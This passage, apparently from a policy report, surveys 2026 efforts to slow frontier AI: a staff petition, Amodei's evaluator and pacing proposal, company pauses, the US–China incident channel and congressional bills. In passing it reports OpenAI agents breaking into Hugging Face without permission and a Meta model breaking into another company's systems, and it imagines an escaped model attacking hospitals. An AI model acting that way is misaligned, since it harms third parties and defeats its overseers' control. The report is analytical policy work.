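| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Only through the companies' own promises | No | Yes, since the evaluators publish reports |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait between models | Only through its own promise | Slightly | Probably, by the evaluators inside the company |
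| US-China dialogue | The two governments have agreed to talk | No | Only if they announce their meetings |
| US-China incident channel | No published duty to send an alert | No | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Nobody, unless it becomes law | It would | That would depend on enforcement |

### What the companies' employees asked for

In July more than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the American government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It doesn't ask anybody to slow down yet. According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), the signatories want to be able to slow AI if that ever becomes necessary.

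An early copy of the "Pacing the Frontier" petition has 1,171 signatures. A week later, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey congressman who also wants mandatory rules for AI, put the number at more than 1,300 in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). The signatories include Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, Pachocki and the chief research officer from OpenAI, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Meta AI's chief scientist. Axios reports that OpenAI helped to word the petition, and that Altman had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down.

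Some of these people can slow their own company's research, but not their rivals'. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps to establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. Such common knowledge is useful if the race is a stag hunt. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

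But a signature is weak evidence of what the signatory's employer will do. Meta AI's chief scientist signed in July, and in September Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pushed back against a coordinated slowdown.

### Amodei's call and the replies

On 12 September Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments helping where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step.

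He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous system might behave. He now believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Martin names them as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and adds that it was still unclear how the industry or the government could proceed.

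OpenAI's reply was the most concrete. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a new law or an exemption from competition law before working on safety. Both companies had announced arrangements with evaluators by mid-November, so this is one September promise that led to action. Somebody still has to set the limits that evaluators would check companies against.

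Altman's promise about speed is much harder to check. In ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), he says AI progress will remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Nobody can observe how fast OpenAI would otherwise have gone, so the company could speed up every year and still say it was pacing itself.

Amodei also ranked possible agreements with countries such as China by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest to agree on. Testing models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage.

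A leading developer can slow down without losing its lead if its rivals slow down too. Suppose an American company is six months ahead of a Chinese one. If both halve their speed, the Chinese company will need 12 months to reach the American company's present level, so the lead doubles when measured in time. If only the American company halves its speed, the Chinese company will catch up in a year.

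### Which companies have slowed down?

Each pause earlier in the year was a company's response to its own problems. Anthropic's freeze on changes to its training environments lasted about a month. It is unclear how long OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face break-in lasted.

The six-week delay and the 14-day wait that Anthropic announced in November were closer to pacing, but their effect is small. If METR is right that the company's pace has doubled, its models would still improve about 1.8 times as fast as before (2 × 46/52) even if it lost six weeks of progress every year.

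None of these steps depended on a rival doing the same, so they show restraint but not coordination. Google and xAI endorsed a slower pace in September but do not appear to have announced a pause of their own.

OpenAI also put off going public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, ABC News reports. The delay may spare the company some pressure from investors, but it doesn't slow research. Anthropic went public in November.

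### The United States and China

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but this did not lead to regular meetings. The subject came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credits that summit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two countries, but the results were modest. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* notes that the new Board of Trade seemed to be meant for "non-sensitive goods", which would leave out AI and advanced chips. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* calls the promise of the summit's new dialogue channels uncertain.

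The US and Chinese governments made more progress in September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September and kept chip export controls out of the proposal. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the talks as candid and constructive.

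Xi then visited Washington, where he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They also agreed to a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. The White House said the two sides would meet for it by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

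On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue. In *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he says it is meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expects the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping people in control. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development.

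Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether the US–China AI dialogue also met that month. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the dialogue should cover next, still described the next session as scheduled for November. Neither government appears to have announced by early December that the session had taken place. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expects the presidents to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which may give them another chance to discuss the matter.

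### Two accounts of the same agreement

The American and Chinese accounts agree that the two countries should talk about AI's risks. They differ on much of the rest.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", which the White House says both leaders agreed to use | Artificial intelligence |
| Purpose of talking | Reduce shared risks, prevent misunderstandings and compare testing methods | Guard against risks, spread AI's benefits and improve relations |
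| Human control | People should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | AI should always remain under human control |
| International rules | Opposes global regulation | Wants the United Nations to play a central role |

The name of the US-China dialogue could affect what it covers. A dialogue about superintelligence could be limited to systems that don't exist yet, while one about AI could cover almost any software. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that the leaders had settled on "super intelligence". Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman was still talking about artificial intelligence, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

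After the Shenzhen summit, the US and China described different results. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives Bessent's account of an agreement on military decisions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one general sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for coordination on safety and for human control. The article doesn't mention an agreement on military decisions, the dialogue or the incident channel. Bessent may well be right about what the leaders said, but it is hard to hold one side to a promise that only the other has described.

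BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to set up minimum guardrails, but Xinhua's account mentions none. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism.

### An alert that nobody has to send

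The incident channel is the most practical thing the two governments have agreed on, but they have not published the rules it would need. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't explain which incidents are serious enough to report, who would staff the channel, or what should happen after an alert.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, American officials could reasonably have decided that they did not need to tell China, because the attack hurt nobody and the victim was another company. They could also have decided that the channel with China was meant for just such cases, in which agents act together without permission. Even an alert sent as soon as OpenAI recognised the break-in in July would have come late, because its staff had seen the first signs in May. Companies hold the information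 that governments would need to share through the channel. California requires large developers to report some incidents, but those reports go to the state.

The United States and the Soviet Union were more precise in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. A possible nuclear explosion is much easier to define than a loss of control over AI.

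Some people in China want similar precision. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues that the two sides should first define a major risk and decide which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They should then settle which incidents to report, how quickly and in how much detail, and what happens to a side that doesn't report them. The American accounts don't mention these duties, and the Chinese government has not publicly committed itself to them.

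Even a vaguely defined communication channel between the United States and China might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a Chinese model escaped and attacked American hospitals, the United States might think the attack was deliberate, and a quick warning from China could stop it from retaliating. But the channel would not slow the research that led to the escape.

### Bills in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill goes much further than anything the companies or the two presidents have agreed to, but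 Congress has not passed it, and unless it does, the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January.

In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Democrats won control of Congress that month, which improves the ban's chances of a hearing. But Trump could veto it, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override the veto.

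A narrower ban would still have to define what it prohibits. Claude was already leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research in August, so a ban that covered such work would halt much of what the company does now. A ban on only a fully closed loop, in which AI improves itself without human involvement, would not stop anyone's current work.

Another bill would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. Inspectors could test this with a drill, and a company that failed should not be running the system. But this requirement would not have prevented the incidents of 2026, in which the hard part was finding out what the agents were doing.

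The administration accepts talks but has resisted limits. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. In Shenzhen he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he acknowledged that it had harmful elements that needed careful management.

### The case against these efforts

The main argument against slowing down is that China would catch up. This is a good argument against a long American pause that China doesn't join, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could not bind a Chinese laboratory. The argument is weak against a limit that both countries keep, but neither government has offered one, so American companies can't yet choose it.

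ABC News reports that some technology leaders also resent the suggestion that they can't keep their systems safe. Their case became weaker in 2026, when one of Meta's models broke into another company's systems during a test.

A slowdown could also be expensive. Martin cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5 per cent of American economic output in 2027. AI shares fell after the September announcements, though Anthropic's rose after its own small delay.

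Chinese observers suspect that American talk of safety is a way to hold their country back. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators think the United States asked for talks because it fears losing the race, and expect it to tighten controls on Chinese AI. The United States did tighten its restrictions on AI chips shortly before the Shenzhen summit. Those restrictions may help the United States keep its lead, but they make it harder to persuade China that the dialogue is really about safety.

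Other critics think these efforts are far too weak. When several heads of state issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* in September, Brakel (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute in *We must pressure AI companies* that companies must immediately limit their use of recursive self-improvement. In November the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) singled out Anthropic, which had published the most detailed plan for slowing down. Anthropic can reply that it has delayed a model when its rivals have not, but a delay of a few weeks doesn't answer the charge that it is racing, and it is still using AI to build better AI.
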